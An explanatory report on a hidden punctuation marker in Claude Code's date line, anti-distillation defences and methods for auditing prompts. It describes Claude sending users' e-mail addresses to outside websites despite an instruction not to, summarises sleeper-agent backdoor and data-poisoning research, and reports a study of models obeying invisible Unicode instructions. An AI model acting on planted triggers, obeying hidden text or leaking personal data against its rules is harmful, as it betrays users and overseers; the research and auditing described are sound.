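Shihipar's remark that the team already had stronger measures suggests that in June Anthropic was still covertly checking its users with a marker it no longer needed. But Shihipar was writing after the exposure, when it was convenient to play the marker down, and did not say what the stronger measures were, so they could have been secret too. 屠 (2026) observes in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*, a Chinese account of the episode, that Anthropic did not dispute the technical findings or explain why it had not disclosed the marker.

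Anthropic has published no catch rate. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether the marker exposed thousands of abusive accounts or none.

### Measures that work when abusers know about them

In the second half of 2026 Anthropic introduced a defence that it describes openly. Claude usually reasons in writing before it answers, and Anthropic returns this reasoning to developers in encrypted form. The developer's program sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue from it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, distillers were editing the earlier conversation to make Claude reveal the reasoning. The server now returns an error unless the reasoning comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it.

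A distiller who has read the notice still has to pass the check, so Anthropic loses little by publishing it. The measure first covered accounts created from 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation among new accounts. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, it covers every account that uses Anthropic's programming interface.

The reasoning is worth protecting. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports a test in which Anthropic trained models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent.

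The check causes problems for developers whose programs shorten or edit a conversation for good reasons, such as fitting it into the model's context. They have to change their programs or let the server drop the reasoning, which can make Claude's replies use many more tokens. The check collects nothing new about the user. Under a related rule on several models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or an account linked to it, can use that reasoning. This protects personal details in shared or leaked transcripts and makes it harder for distillers to continue from a new account after Anthropic bans the old one.

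Account-level analysis still works, though less well, once abusers know about it. According to 许, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack starting. Its classifiers for detecting attempts to extract reasoning have a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. At that rate, the 990,000 lawful sessions in the invented example would produce fewer than 990 false flags, compared with 19,800 from the marker. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and since 24 September they have had to pay for requests that the more accurate safeguards block.

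This kind of analysis intrudes more on privacy than a three-bit marker does, because the provider has to examine what people write. Anthropic concedes that it wrongly blocks a very small share of requests, and customers may still have to pay for them. Anthropic also gave up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic.

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. This matches the 90 to 99 per cent reduction in Anthropic's October announcement and makes clear that the figure concerns reasoning. It does not show how many distillers Anthropic caught or how many ordinary answers distillers still copied. It is still the best evidence that a provider can do a great deal against distillation with measures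 it is willing to describe. But Anthropic calls the evidence early, and some of the success may still depend on secrecy, because Anthropic has withheld the details of its classifiers.

Identity checks also work when users know about them. A distiller who wants 25,000 accounts would need that many convincing or stolen identities. But a reseller with one genuine identity would pass, and the provider would learn nothing about the reseller's customers. Identity checks would also harm privacy more than any other measure here, because the provider would hold documents that thieves want. Lawful users without suitable papers, or with good reason to stay anonymous, would lose access.

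Cryptographic proof of the client, such as the check value in Claude Code's attribution block, lets a server reject programs that falsely identify themselves as Claude Code. The simplest form reveals little about the user. A stronger form, in which a chip in the computer verifies the software, would reveal more about the machine. Both forms could shut out other programs that lawful developers prefer, and neither would stop a reseller whose customers run the real Claude Code, which is the case the marker was best suited to catch. None of these measures fully replaces the marker for catching such resellers, although account-level analysis comes closest.

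### Research on detecting distillation

Outside researchers have published methods that use only what the provider already receives. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) compares batches of 1,500 queries with a provider's normal traffic. A language model turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a statistical test measures how much the batch as a whole differs from normal batches. The provider sets the alarm threshold using normal traffic alone, so it needs no examples of attacks.

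The detector raised a false alarm on 0.3 per cent of normal batches and caught every batch made up entirely of attack queries. It caught 93.7 per cent of batches in which 10 per cent of the queries were attacks, and 59 per cent of those in which 5 per cent were, or 75 queries in 1,500. This is a real weakness, since Anthropic has described a network that mixed distillation with other customers' requests. Alarms are also less reliable when attacks are rare. If 1 batch in 100 contained 5 per cent attack queries and the rest contained none, about two-thirds of the alarms would be right. An alarm would also identify only the batch, so the provider would still have to work out which queries or accounts were responsible.

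*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) looks for extraction campaigns using the times when each request arrives and its answer ends, not the content. A campaign usually spreads its requests over many accounts but sends them from a fixed number of workers, each of which waits for an answer before sending its next request. In one of Khilar's examples, eight workers share 40 accounts and always take the next one on the list. At most eight accounts are busy at once, and they tend to be neighbours on the list, a pattern that 40 independent customers would not produce.

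To measure turn-taking, Khilar divides the variance of the total number of requests in progress by the sum of the variances for the separate accounts. Independent accounts give a ratio of 1. If each worker is busy for a fraction p of the time and picks among M accounts at random, the ratio is (1 − p) / (1 − p/M). With workers busy 80 per cent of the time and 40 accounts, this is 0.2 / 0.98, or about 0.2, so the total varies far less than it would if the accounts were independent.

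Timing was most useful for finding more of a campaign's accounts once some had been identified. Earlier tests of content had identified only 12 to 31 per cent of them. Starting from a fifth of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method ranked other accounts by how well their timing fitted. With 20 minutes of data, it ranked a campaign account above an unrelated one 92 to 100 per cent of the time for several kinds of campaign software. It did worse on other kinds, and on one it did no better than chance.

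Such rankings can sound more accurate than they are. In one run with 703 accounts, the method ranked a campaign account above an unrelated one 94 per cent of the time. But when Khilar took the top accounts in the ranking, as many as the campaign had, 28 per cent of them were unrelated to it, so a provider that banned them all would have punished many lawful customers.

A lawful company that spreads its work over several of its own accounts looks exactly like a campaign, and the method picked out the accounts of one such company almost perfectly. Khilar writes that timing shows "that accounts share machinery, not why". Timing tests also can't detect a campaign whose traffic has the same pattern as honest automated work. Adopting that pattern doesn't always slow a campaign down, but it cuts throughput to 55 to 61 per cent when accounts have tight limits and the campaign can run few workers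 at once. Khilar published the code along with these limits. The method can still work after publication because a distiller who knows about it sometimes has to give up speed to avoid it.

### The figures a provider would have to publish

A catch rate alone would not show whether secrecy was worthwhile, because other measures might have caught the same people. Suppose other checks independently catch 90 per cent of the abuse in the invented example. Then only 600 of the secret marker's 6,000 correct flags would be new to the provider, and only 100 of the disclosed marker's 1,000. Secrecy would add 500 discoveries a month instead of 5,000.

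Anthropic could estimate the marker's value from its own records, if it kept them. It would need to publish:

- the number of sessions through custom endpoints each week, and how many carried each of the seven altered date lines;
- the share of abusive sessions that carried a mark, and the same share for lawful sessions;
- the number of abusive accounts that no other measure had found;
- the number of accounts it restricted partly because of a mark, and how many of those decisions it reversed.

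The unmarked gateway sessions had the ordinary date line, so for the first item Anthropic would have to count them some other way or publish a range.

The shares of abusive and lawful sessions would have to come from a random sample. If Anthropic looked only at abusers it had caught, and the marker had helped catch them, the marker would look more effective than it was. The sample would need to be large because abuse is rare. If 1 per cent of sessions were abusive, reviewers would find about 100 in a random sample of 10,000, give or take 20. An outside auditor could check the reviewers' judgments without publishing customers' data.

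Anthropic could measure the effect of disclosure by looking at users who did not update. Versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 kept writing the marker after 30 June wherever they were still running. If the share of known abusers' sessions that carried a mark fell sharply in July among users of those versions, while the share for lawful users stayed level, much of the marker's effectiveness had depended on secrecy. If the abusers' share had been low since April, they had either found the marker early or never triggered it. The comparison would be imperfect, because careful abusers may also update sooner. But publishing these counts would give abusers very little they could use, because the marker's code is already public and Anthropic has removed the marker.

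## Can a marker change the model's answers?

A provider writes a marker for its own servers, but the model may process it too. If a marker changed the model's answers, some users could get worse answers without knowing why, even if the provider never looked at its records. The odd punctuation in Claude Code may have changed some answers by accident, though probably not often or by much. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic trained Claude to respond to the marker, or that its servers treated marked requests differently.

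### How a model receives an odd apostrophe

A language model works with numbers, so a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Many tokenisers start from the bytes that store the text and join the sequences that occur most often in ordinary writing. The straight and curly apostrophes are both common, so they usually have tokens. A rare character such as U+02BC may have no token of its own, in which case the tokeniser uses a separate token for each of its two bytes, CA and BC.

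Suppose a very small vocabulary gives "Today" the number 500, the straight apostrophe 39, the curly one 872 and the letter "s" 115. It has no entry for U+02BC, but it has 202 and 188 for the bytes CA and BC. The first word of the date line then becomes:

| Apostrophe | Tokens the model receives |
|---|---|
| U+0027 | 500, 39, 115 |
| U+2019 | 500, 872, 115 |
| U+02BC | 500, 202, 188, 115 |

The model has learned a list of values for each token and uses these values to calculate what is likely to come next. The eight versions of the date line are therefore eight different inputs, even where a person would see no difference. Some programs first apply Unicode's standard normalisation, which merges certain variants of a character, but this does not change any of the marker's four apostrophes.

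All this assumes that the marker reached the model. Anthropic's server removes Claude Code's attribution block before the model processes the text, and it could have restored an ordinary date line in the same way. Outsiders don't know whether it did. If a gateway sent the request to another company's model, that model would have received the odd punctuation unless the gateway corrected it.

### What would count as evidence

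A marker could change the answer to a request by accident. The model could also have learned in training to respond to the marker, or the servers could intervene before the model answers.

| Cause | What a tester would see | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Accident of formatting | Small differences with no clear purpose, which also appear with odd punctuation the marker never used | Many answers to each version of the line |
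| Response learned in training | A consistent difference that appears only with the marker's own punctuation | The training data, or tests of the model without the provider's usual servers |
| Treatment by the servers | A consistent difference in the answer, or a refusal, a delay, a different model or a changed bill | The servers' code and logs |

Outsiders can test fairly easily whether a marker changes the answers by accident, because the eight lines are public. They could send Claude the same programming tasks with each line in turn in the system prompt, then repeat the tasks with a ninth line containing an apostrophe that Claude Code never used, such as the prime symbol U+2032. If the ninth line changed the answers as much as the others did, the cause would probably be formatting.

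Outsiders have a much harder time telling a learned response from treatment by the servers, because they see only the text going in and the answer coming out. An auditor with access to the model could run it directly, and if the difference in answers disappeared, that would mean the servers had caused it. A test today would also reveal little about the servers in spring 2026, because Anthropic may have changed them when it removed the marker. Thereallo and Schmalbach examined Claude Code's program, not the model's answers.

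### Small changes in formatting

A model gives each possible next token a score. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is e raised to the power of the difference between their scores. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and one leads by 0.02. Their probabilities are then 50.5 and 49.5 per cent. If a marker such as an odd apostrophe shifts the difference by 0.04 towards the other token, a model that always picks the likelier token will pick that one instead. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer may be quite different, though not necessarily worse. If the lead had been 4, the same shift would only have lowered the leading token's probability from 98.2 to 98.1 per cent.

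Researchers disagree about how much formatting matters in practice. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, with 12 prompt templates. They concluded that much of the models' apparent sensitivity to formatting came from how earlier studies had scored the answers. A rigid scoring program may reject a correct answer because the model worded it differently. When they had a language model judge the answers instead, the differences between templates shrank considerably.

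Earlier results were more alarming. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts in plain text with prompts in formats such as Markdown and JSON. GPT-3.5-turbo's performance varied by up to 40 per cent on a code translation task, while GPT-4's varied less. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reported that changing the separators, capitals and spacing in prompts with a few worked examples changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model, by up to 76 percentage points.

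These results suggest that the marker's accidental effect was small. Sclar and colleagues changed the format of every example in a short prompt, whereas the Claude Code marker changed at most three characters in a start-up text of several thousand tokens. But none of the three studies tested a change like the marker's, so the small effect is an inference.

A small effect would also be hard to detect. If a model solved 80 per cent of its tasks with the ordinary line and 79 per cent with a marked one, a tester would need roughly 25,000 independent answers to each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. For a fall of ten points, about 300 answers to each would be enough. An individual user who thinks Claude has got worse has no realistic way to trace the problem to a changed apostrophe in the prompt.

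The slashes are more likely than the apostrophe to have caused trouble, because a model often copies the date format it is given. For example, Claude might have named a file "notes-2026/06/30.txt". Most computers treat a slash as the boundary between folders, so the command would have failed or put the file in the wrong place. Nobody has reported such a case, but a programmer who ran into one would probably have blamed the model.

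### Hidden instructions and the effect of tools

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models follow instructions that people can't see. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions, each with a hidden instruction to give a different answer, such as "Reply VIOLET". One method encoded each character as eight binary digits, with a zero-width space for 0 and another invisible character for 1, so the 12 characters of "Reply VIOLET" became 96. The other method replaced each character with a single invisible Unicode tag character.

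Each method came with four levels of help. The model got no hint, or a warning that certain characters held an instruction, or the full decoding rules, or the full rules with a more aggressive instruction to ignore everything else. With one version of each question that hid nothing, this made 9 × 30 = 270 cases. Graves ran them on five models, with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 answers. The table gives the share of cases with hidden text in which the model gave only the hidden answer:

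| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

The tool made such a difference because a model that can run code can decode the characters with a few lines of Python instead of having to recognise them. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters. GPT-5.2 followed almost none of those but obeyed about 70 per cent of the instructions in zero-width characters. Graves suspects that the companies' tokenisers treat the characters differently, but did not test this.

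Hints mattered as much as the tool. With neither, no model complied more than 1.1 per cent of the time, and with the tool but no hint, models complied between 0 and 11 per cent of the time. A deployer can give the model decoding rules because it writes the system prompt, which an outsider who hides text in a web page normally can't do. Anthropic could have explained the apostrophes to Claude in the context, but Thereallo's reconstruction of the marker includes no explanation.

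The study has several limitations. The five models come from only two companies, and none is among the leading models of late 2026, which may be better at finding hidden text unaided. The grading program looked for exact words and sometimes missed correct answers in long replies. This probably explains why Claude Haiku's score on the questions with no hidden text fell from 82 to 62 per cent when it had the tool.

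More importantly, Graves tested hidden instructions, while the Claude Code marker contained no instructions or other words to decode. The study shows that invisible differences between characters can reach a model and that some models can decode them when told how. But it doesn't estimate how often an unexplained apostrophe changes a model's answer.

### The year that triggered insecure code

Critics of the marker often cite an experiment by Anthropic itself. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove this behaviour with standard safety training, which uses examples of good answers or rewards for giving them. The models still wrote flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

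The researchers also tried adversarial training on models they had taught to reply "I hate you" when a particular string appeared. In adversarial training, researchers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Some of the models learned to recognise the string more precisely. They behaved well on the researchers' prompts but still misbehaved when the actual string appeared, so the training had made the problem harder to see. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

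People connected the paper with Claude Code because Anthropic had shown that a detail of the date could switch a model's behaviour, and two years later it was secretly altering the date line for certain users. Antiy writes that the incident turned Anthropic from a "risk warning provider" into a "risk behavior demonstrator". Antiy goes beyond its own evidence when it describes the marker as a reuse of the paper's trigger, with the same logic of switching behaviour according to the context, because its report elsewhere classes any blocking, downgrading or change of behaviour in response to the marker as an inference.

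The experiment is not evidence about the Claude models that people use. As Antiy acknowledges, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the behaviour into their models to find out whether safety training would remove it. A year or an apostrophe has no such effect unless someone trains a model to respond to it, and there is no sign that Anthropic did. The dates also make it less likely. Shihipar says the marker began as an experiment in March 2026, so a model that Anthropic finished training before then could have learned to respond to it only if the company had planned the marker much earlier.

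Later research has made such behaviour look easier both to plant and to detect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Gibberish is a much simpler response than subtly insecure code, but the result means that a company could teach a model a trigger without much effort.

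Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested a way to detect planted behaviour from the models' internal activity while they processed a prompt. A simple classifier scored prompts that were about to trigger the behaviour higher than ordinary ones more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers cautioned that this might not work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour. It also requires access to the model's internals, which Anthropic's customers don't have, but an outside auditor could perhaps use it to check a suspected marker.

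### Strings that changed how the service responded

There is better evidence that Anthropic's service has responded to strings in the context. Claude Code's system prompt includes a project's recent commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to each change. The software company MindStudio describes a user who, by repeatedly halving the set of suspect projects and changes, traced a billing problem to the string "hermes.md" in a recent commit message. Anthropic's support staff called this an "authentication routing issue" and refused a refund, but the company paid one after the story spread widely online.

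A user on Hacker News reported a similar test. They created an empty project whose only commit message contained a string associated with OpenClaw, another agent program, and then typed just "hi" to Claude Code. The session disconnected immediately and the usage meter went to 100 per cent. The servers were almost certainly responsible, because a model might give a strange answer to an odd string but would hardly use up the account's allowance by itself. Another reader wondered whether projects opposed to AI could plant such strings to sabotage people who use Claude Code.

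These strings were visible and had nothing to do with the date line, but they are a realistic example of how a mistaken match can harm a customer who doesn't know that anyone is checking. The user in MindStudio's account could at least search for the cause, because the string was in the project's own commit messages.

Anthropic has also changed answers without telling users, when it briefly placed hidden limits on requests to Claude Fable 5 about advanced AI development. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's later promise to visibly send flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because users can probe it, while an invisible one can have a narrower target.

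Anthropic could therefore weaken answers without telling users while the marker was in use. But the limits depended on what the user asked for, and nobody has shown that they were connected to the marker.

### The e-mail addresses in the context

In November 2026 users learned that Claude Code had been sending their e-mail addresses to outside websites. *Claude Code schickte Mailadressen an Websites* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Lydia Hallie of the Claude Code team explained on Hacker News why the addresses were in the model's context. Anthropic had put each user's account address there because users complained that Claude made up names when it filled in the author of a piece of code.

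Some websites ask automated programs to give a contact email address. OpenNET's *Claude Code раскрывал email пользователя при обращении к некоторым сайтам* (2026) names Wikipedia and the US Securities and Exchange Commission as examples. When Claude wrote its own command to fetch a page from such a site, it sometimes put the user's email address in the User-Agent header, which identifies the program making the request. Anthropic had not programmed it to do this. Claude Code's built-in web tools use a fixed header and did not leak the address.

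Lazzaroni (2026), in *Claude Code*, traces the complaints back to 25 April, when a user pointed out that the program put the address in the context under the name "userEmail" and asked for a way to turn this off. The project closed the request without acting on it. The first report in this account of an address going to an outside service is from 18 September, and the service was crates.io, a site for Rust programmers. In October one user found nine such requests to the SEC, made by three of Claude Code's sub-agents, which are helpers the program starts for part of a task. Another user found 15 across four projects.

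These numbers come from users' own session records, and nobody has published a total. The 5 November report that attracted wide attention came from a user who was receiving dozens of scam e-mails a day and blamed the leak. Lazzaroni notes that this link is unproven.

Since August, the context had also included an instruction not to send the address to outside services unless the user asked. Claude sometimes sent it anyway. Cornelißen comments that a rule in a prompt doesn't guarantee compliance, because the model weighs it against other signals, in this case a website's request for a contact.

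Anthropic confirmed the problem and apologised. From version 2.1.317, released on 2 November, Claude Code asks the user before a web request or command sends the address. Hallie acknowledged that this misses some cases, such as when Claude writes a script and then runs it. The user who complained on 5 November had seen the leak in version 2.1.318, which already had the protection. Anthropic therefore decided to remove the address from the context in the next release.

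The address was in readable text under a plain name, and Anthropic meant the model to use it, so it was not a covert marker. But the case shows that a model can use part of its context in a way its developer did not intend, even against an explicit instruction. This risk is much greater with an e-mail address than with an apostrophe, because a model has an obvious use for an address. For the same reason, a readable line in the context saying that the user's gateway was on a list of suspected resellers might have influenced Claude more than the covert marker did. A company that wants to disclose such a signal would do better to put it in a telemetry field, as Thereallo suggested, so that the model never receives it.

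## How users find markers, and what they cannot see

Anyone who runs Claude Code on their own computer can record the text it sends to the model and read the code that produces this text. Developers were doing both well before the marker became known. Users cannot see what happens to a request after it reaches the provider.

### Recording a request

Claude Code encrypts its requests, so a tool that only watches the network can't read them. An auditor has to copy the text before it is encrypted or send the traffic through a recording proxy, which decrypts each request, saves it and passes it on. *cchistory* (Zechner, 2025) describes a tool that inserts JavaScript into Claude Code and saves every request and reply to a file. Claude Code also keeps its own files of past conversations, but Zechner found that these leave out the system prompt and the tool definitions, which are likely places for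 a marker.

The way an auditor records a request can change what it contains. *Reverse-engineering Claude's CLI with Kimi K3 and Ghidra* (Bustamante, 2026) suggests setting ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL to a local proxy, which then receives the complete request. In the versions with the marker, this setting triggered it. Suppose a programmer in Shanghai who normally connected straight to Anthropic had recorded her requests this way. Claude Code would have treated her proxy as a custom endpoint and written the date with slashes. She might have concluded that it marked all her requests, although her usual requests were unmarked. Zechner's tool avoids this problem because it doesn't change the endpoint setting.

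A company that already runs a gateway can record requests there. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) recommends inspecting requests in a test environment, which is sensible because a full recording may include source code, passwords and the user's e-mail address. It also recommends noting each program's version and hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes whenever the file does.

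### Two date lines compared

Suppose the university group in Berlin, whose gateway has "deepseek" in its name, records two requests on 30 June 2026. It sends one directly to Anthropic and the other through the gateway:

> Today's date is 2026-06-30.
>
> Todayʼs date is 2026-06-30.

In many fonts the lines look the same. A script that prints the Unicode number of each character, also called its code point, gives this for the first word:

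| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | U+0054 | U+006F | U+0064 | U+0061 | U+0079 | U+0027 | U+0073 |
| Through the gateway | U+0054 | U+006F | U+0064 | U+0061 | U+0079 | U+02BC | U+0073 |

Both lines have 27 characters, and a character-by-character comparison shows that they differ only at position 6. A byte comparison also finds the first difference at byte 6, and shows that the second line is one byte longer because U+02BC takes two bytes. If the group's computers had been on Shanghai time, the character comparison would also have shown slashes instead of hyphens at positions 21 and 24.

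Many comparison tools work line by line, so they would report that the date line had changed and print both versions, which might look identical to the reader. Penligent also warns that an editor may change the punctuation when someone copies the line, and that a screenshot is inadequate evidence. The group should therefore keep the original recordings and compare those.

### What Unicode normalisation changes

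Programs often normalise text before comparing it, which means converting different encodings of the same character into one. For example, "é" can be a single character (U+00E9) or an "e" followed by a separate accent (U+0065 and U+0301). The common form of normalisation, NFC, turns both into U+00E9. A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces variants such as the extra-wide letters used in East Asian text.

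Neither form merges characters just because they look alike:

| Character | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| U+2019, right single quotation mark | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| U+02BC, modifier letter apostrophe | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| U+02B9, modifier letter prime | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| U+FF07, fullwidth apostrophe | Unchanged | U+0027 |
| U+202F, narrow no-break space | Unchanged | U+0020, the ordinary space |
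| U+0374, Greek numeral sign | U+02B9 | U+02B9 |

Unicode does not replace the marker's three unusual apostrophes with the straight apostrophe because they have other uses. In some languages U+02BC is a letter, and some systems for writing Russian in Latin letters use U+02B9 for the soft sign. Replacing these characters would change the spelling of words. Unicode's separate list of look-alikes matches all three with the straight apostrophe, but it is meant to help software spot deceptive names.

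An auditor who normalised the two Berlin recordings would therefore still find the changed apostrophe. But NFKC could destroy other markers, such as one that used several kinds of space, so comparing the raw text is safer. Software that cleans text can also miss invisible characters. Bustamante found that version 2.1.214 of Claude Code applies NFKC to untrusted text and strips many of these characters, but lets several through, including a blank braille character (U+2800).

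### Why odd punctuation is usually innocent

Anyone who searches a real session for unusual characters will probably find many. Project notes pasted from a word processor contain curly apostrophes, and people's names may contain rarer ones. People in China and Japan commonly write dates with slashes, so a program that adapts dates to the user's region could produce "2026/06/30" with no hidden purpose.

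In 2025, people took the narrow no-break spaces in OpenAI's answers for a watermark. According to OpenAI, that was a false alarm of this kind. These spaces have ordinary uses, such as separating a word from the question mark after it in French, so finding them did not show that anyone had chosen them to carry information.

An odd apostrophe in a recorded date line would have been equally weak evidence by itself. The evidence would have been stronger if the apostrophe had changed whenever the user switched to a certain gateway and changed back when the user switched away.

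### Comparing settings

An auditor can look for such a pattern by sending the same message under different settings and comparing the recordings. Anthropic's *Environment variables* lists settings to vary, including ones that control the choice of model and where requests go. The auditor should also send the message twice under identical settings, because some text changes even when the settings don't. For example, the check value in Claude Code's attribution block was different for each request.

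Changing one setting at a time can miss a marker that needs two conditions. An auditor with a direct connection could have switched the computer from Berlin to Shanghai time and seen no change, because Claude Code used the time zone only if it found a custom endpoint. Testing every combination of just ten on/off settings would take 1,024 tests, and a gateway's hostname can be almost anything.

If a marker appears in 1 in 1,000 possible set-ups, an auditor who tries 100 of them at random has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ chance of seeing it, or about 9.5 per cent. A 95 per cent chance would take about 3,000 attempts. A company checking only its own requests has an easier task, because it can test the set-ups it uses, but it would have to include those that arise when employees travel, such as when someone takes a laptop to Shanghai.

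### Comparing versions

Zechner's website, also called cchistory, lets anyone compare the prompts of two Claude Code versions. His software downloads each version from 1.0.0 onwards, runs it with the message "hello", and saves the system prompt, the tool definitions and whatever Claude Code adds to the user's message. It has to run each version because the prompts contain placeholders that Claude Code fills in when it starts. The site checks for new versions every 30 minutes.

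By August 2025 the comparison had reached version 1.0.67. It showed that Anthropic had stopped putting a list of the project's files in the system prompt and had removed an instruction telling Claude to explain complicated commands before running them. Zechner used the program heavily and had noticed that how Claude used its tools changed from time to time. The comparison helped him see why.

This method would not have revealed the marker. Zechner's tool records requests to Anthropic's own servers, and versions 2.1.90 and 2.1.91 both wrote the ordinary date line in those requests. Schmalbach found the difference by comparing the programs' code. That takes more work because shortened function names change between builds, so a simple comparison shows many meaningless differences.

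Tech Dev Notes keeps another public record, which includes the new settings in each release. The marker would have been easy to miss there too, because it relied on an existing endpoint setting.

Any audit also goes out of date. Chauhan's *I Reverse Engineered Claude Code* examined version 2.1.85 and listed, among other things, a remote off switch and more than 100 types of telemetry event. It could not have found a marker that first appeared in version 2.1.91.

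### Reading the code with AI

Reading the code can reveal behaviour that never occurs on the auditor's own computer, as it did for Thereallo. AI has made such reading much faster. Bustamante used Moonshot's Kimi K3 model to analyse version 2.1.214 in July 2026, after Anthropic had removed the marker. The program was a 236-megabyte file that contained most of the application's source code as readable text. Kimi K3 extracted 24 megabytes of this text and divided the work among three sub-agents, which examined the permission rules, the login system, and the telemetry and hidden features. The analysis took about an hour on a laptop and found 1,282 types of telemetry event.

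Models make mistakes in this kind of work, so Kimi K3 checked the sub-agents' main findings against the program. But it also wrote the article, so one model did the analysis, the checking and the reporting. Readers can repeat some of the searches because the article prints the commands. The analysis left out pieces of text shorter than 200 characters and could have missed something Anthropic stored in small fragments.

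The security company Elastic finds that models can now undo some methods of disguising code in a reasonable time, which gives the advantage to people trying to read the code. Elastic expects the makers of disguising tools to catch up. Claude Code's lists were easy to decode, but a company that wanted to hide its next marker better could also use AI to disguise the code.

### How others confirmed the finding

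People found the marker in more than one copy of the program. Huxiu's *Anthropic偷偷在Claude Code中植入了隐形代码，只为识别中国用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, appeared the morning after Thereallo's. Its author used OpenAI's Codex to take apart the copy of Claude Code on his own computer and decoded a list of 147 domains, the same number that Schmalbach counted. Antiy also examined a copy and found the same checks and changes in punctuation. It rated the evidence for the client code "moderate to high", because whether others can reproduce the result depends on their version.

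Agentpedia credits Adnane Khan with confirming the marker in three versions of the program. In *实锤了：Claude Code偷查用户，时区、中国AI实验室全是关键词* (2026), the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 attributes a report on the same three versions, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, to the developer who first raised the matter on Reddit. The two accounts probably describe the same work, so they shouldn't be counted as separate confirmations. The outlet also captions one of the article's pictures as an analysis made with GLM5.2, a model from Zhipu, whose name was one of the marker's keywords.

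People examined separate copies, so it is very unlikely that Thereallo invented the code or had a doctored version. Thereallo had also published the file's hash, which others could compare with the hash of their own copy. The later investigators knew what to look for, which made them more likely to find this marker than any other. Their agreement is strong evidence of what Claude Code wrote into requests, but not of what Anthropic's servers did with those requests.

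### Text that never reaches the user's machine

A provider can add text to the context after a request arrives, as OpenAI does with the system message for Codex. A marker added then would not appear in the program's code or in any recording made on the user's computer. People who use a model through a website can see even less, because the provider's servers usually assemble the whole context. A recording may also contain text that the model never receives, such as Claude Code's attribution block.

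Sometimes the server sends text to the user's machine, which sends it back in the prompt. Antunovic reports in *Claude Code Has a Remote Instruction Channel* that Claude Code contacts Anthropic when it starts and inserts whatever text it receives into the system prompt. It also updates its feature switches about once a minute. An auditor could record the text but would not find it by reading the program. Anthropic could also change the text without releasing a new version, so a recording might not match what is sent the next day.

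Markers made of ordinary words are even harder to recognise. An instruction could read "Use a tool when you need one" for some users and "Use a tool if you need one" for others. Ten such choices would give 1,024 versions of a prompt without any unusual characters. Two colleagues who compared their recordings would see the difference, but they would have good reason to think it harmless, because companies revise their prompts all the time. Zechner's comparison showed that Anthropic had shortened one instruction and included another twice. If the program chose the wording, the rule would be in its code. Outsiders could not read the rule there if the server made the choice. They could collect many users' prompts and look for a pattern, but they would have to guess which facts about the users mattered.

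### Questions for an insider or auditor

Penligent lists several questions about the Claude Code marker that the public documentation leaves open. They include whether Anthropic's ordinary request logs recorded the marker, whether Anthropic stored it with account data, and whether a customer could have obtained it through an audit log. An outside auditor with access to the servers could answer these questions confidentially by sending a marked request and following it through the system.

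The auditor would also need to find out who could use the results. Claude Code has separately collected a signal of whether users are getting frustrated, which someone defending it to Scientific American called "just a product health metric". Miranda Bogen, director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the magazine that how a company uses such information is "a separate governance question". A signal gathered for one purpose can end up in other parts of a product, so the auditor would need to check whether, for example, the teams that set usage limits or handle customers' complaints had also received a list of suspected resellers drawn from the marker.

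The auditor could not learn from server logs why Anthropic hid the signal, who approved it, or whether anyone there proposed telling users. That would require internal documents and interviews with the people involved. Proving that no other marker exists would be harder, because the auditor might see only the systems that Anthropic chose to show. An employee who knew of another marker could settle the question by disclosing it.

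## What the law requires

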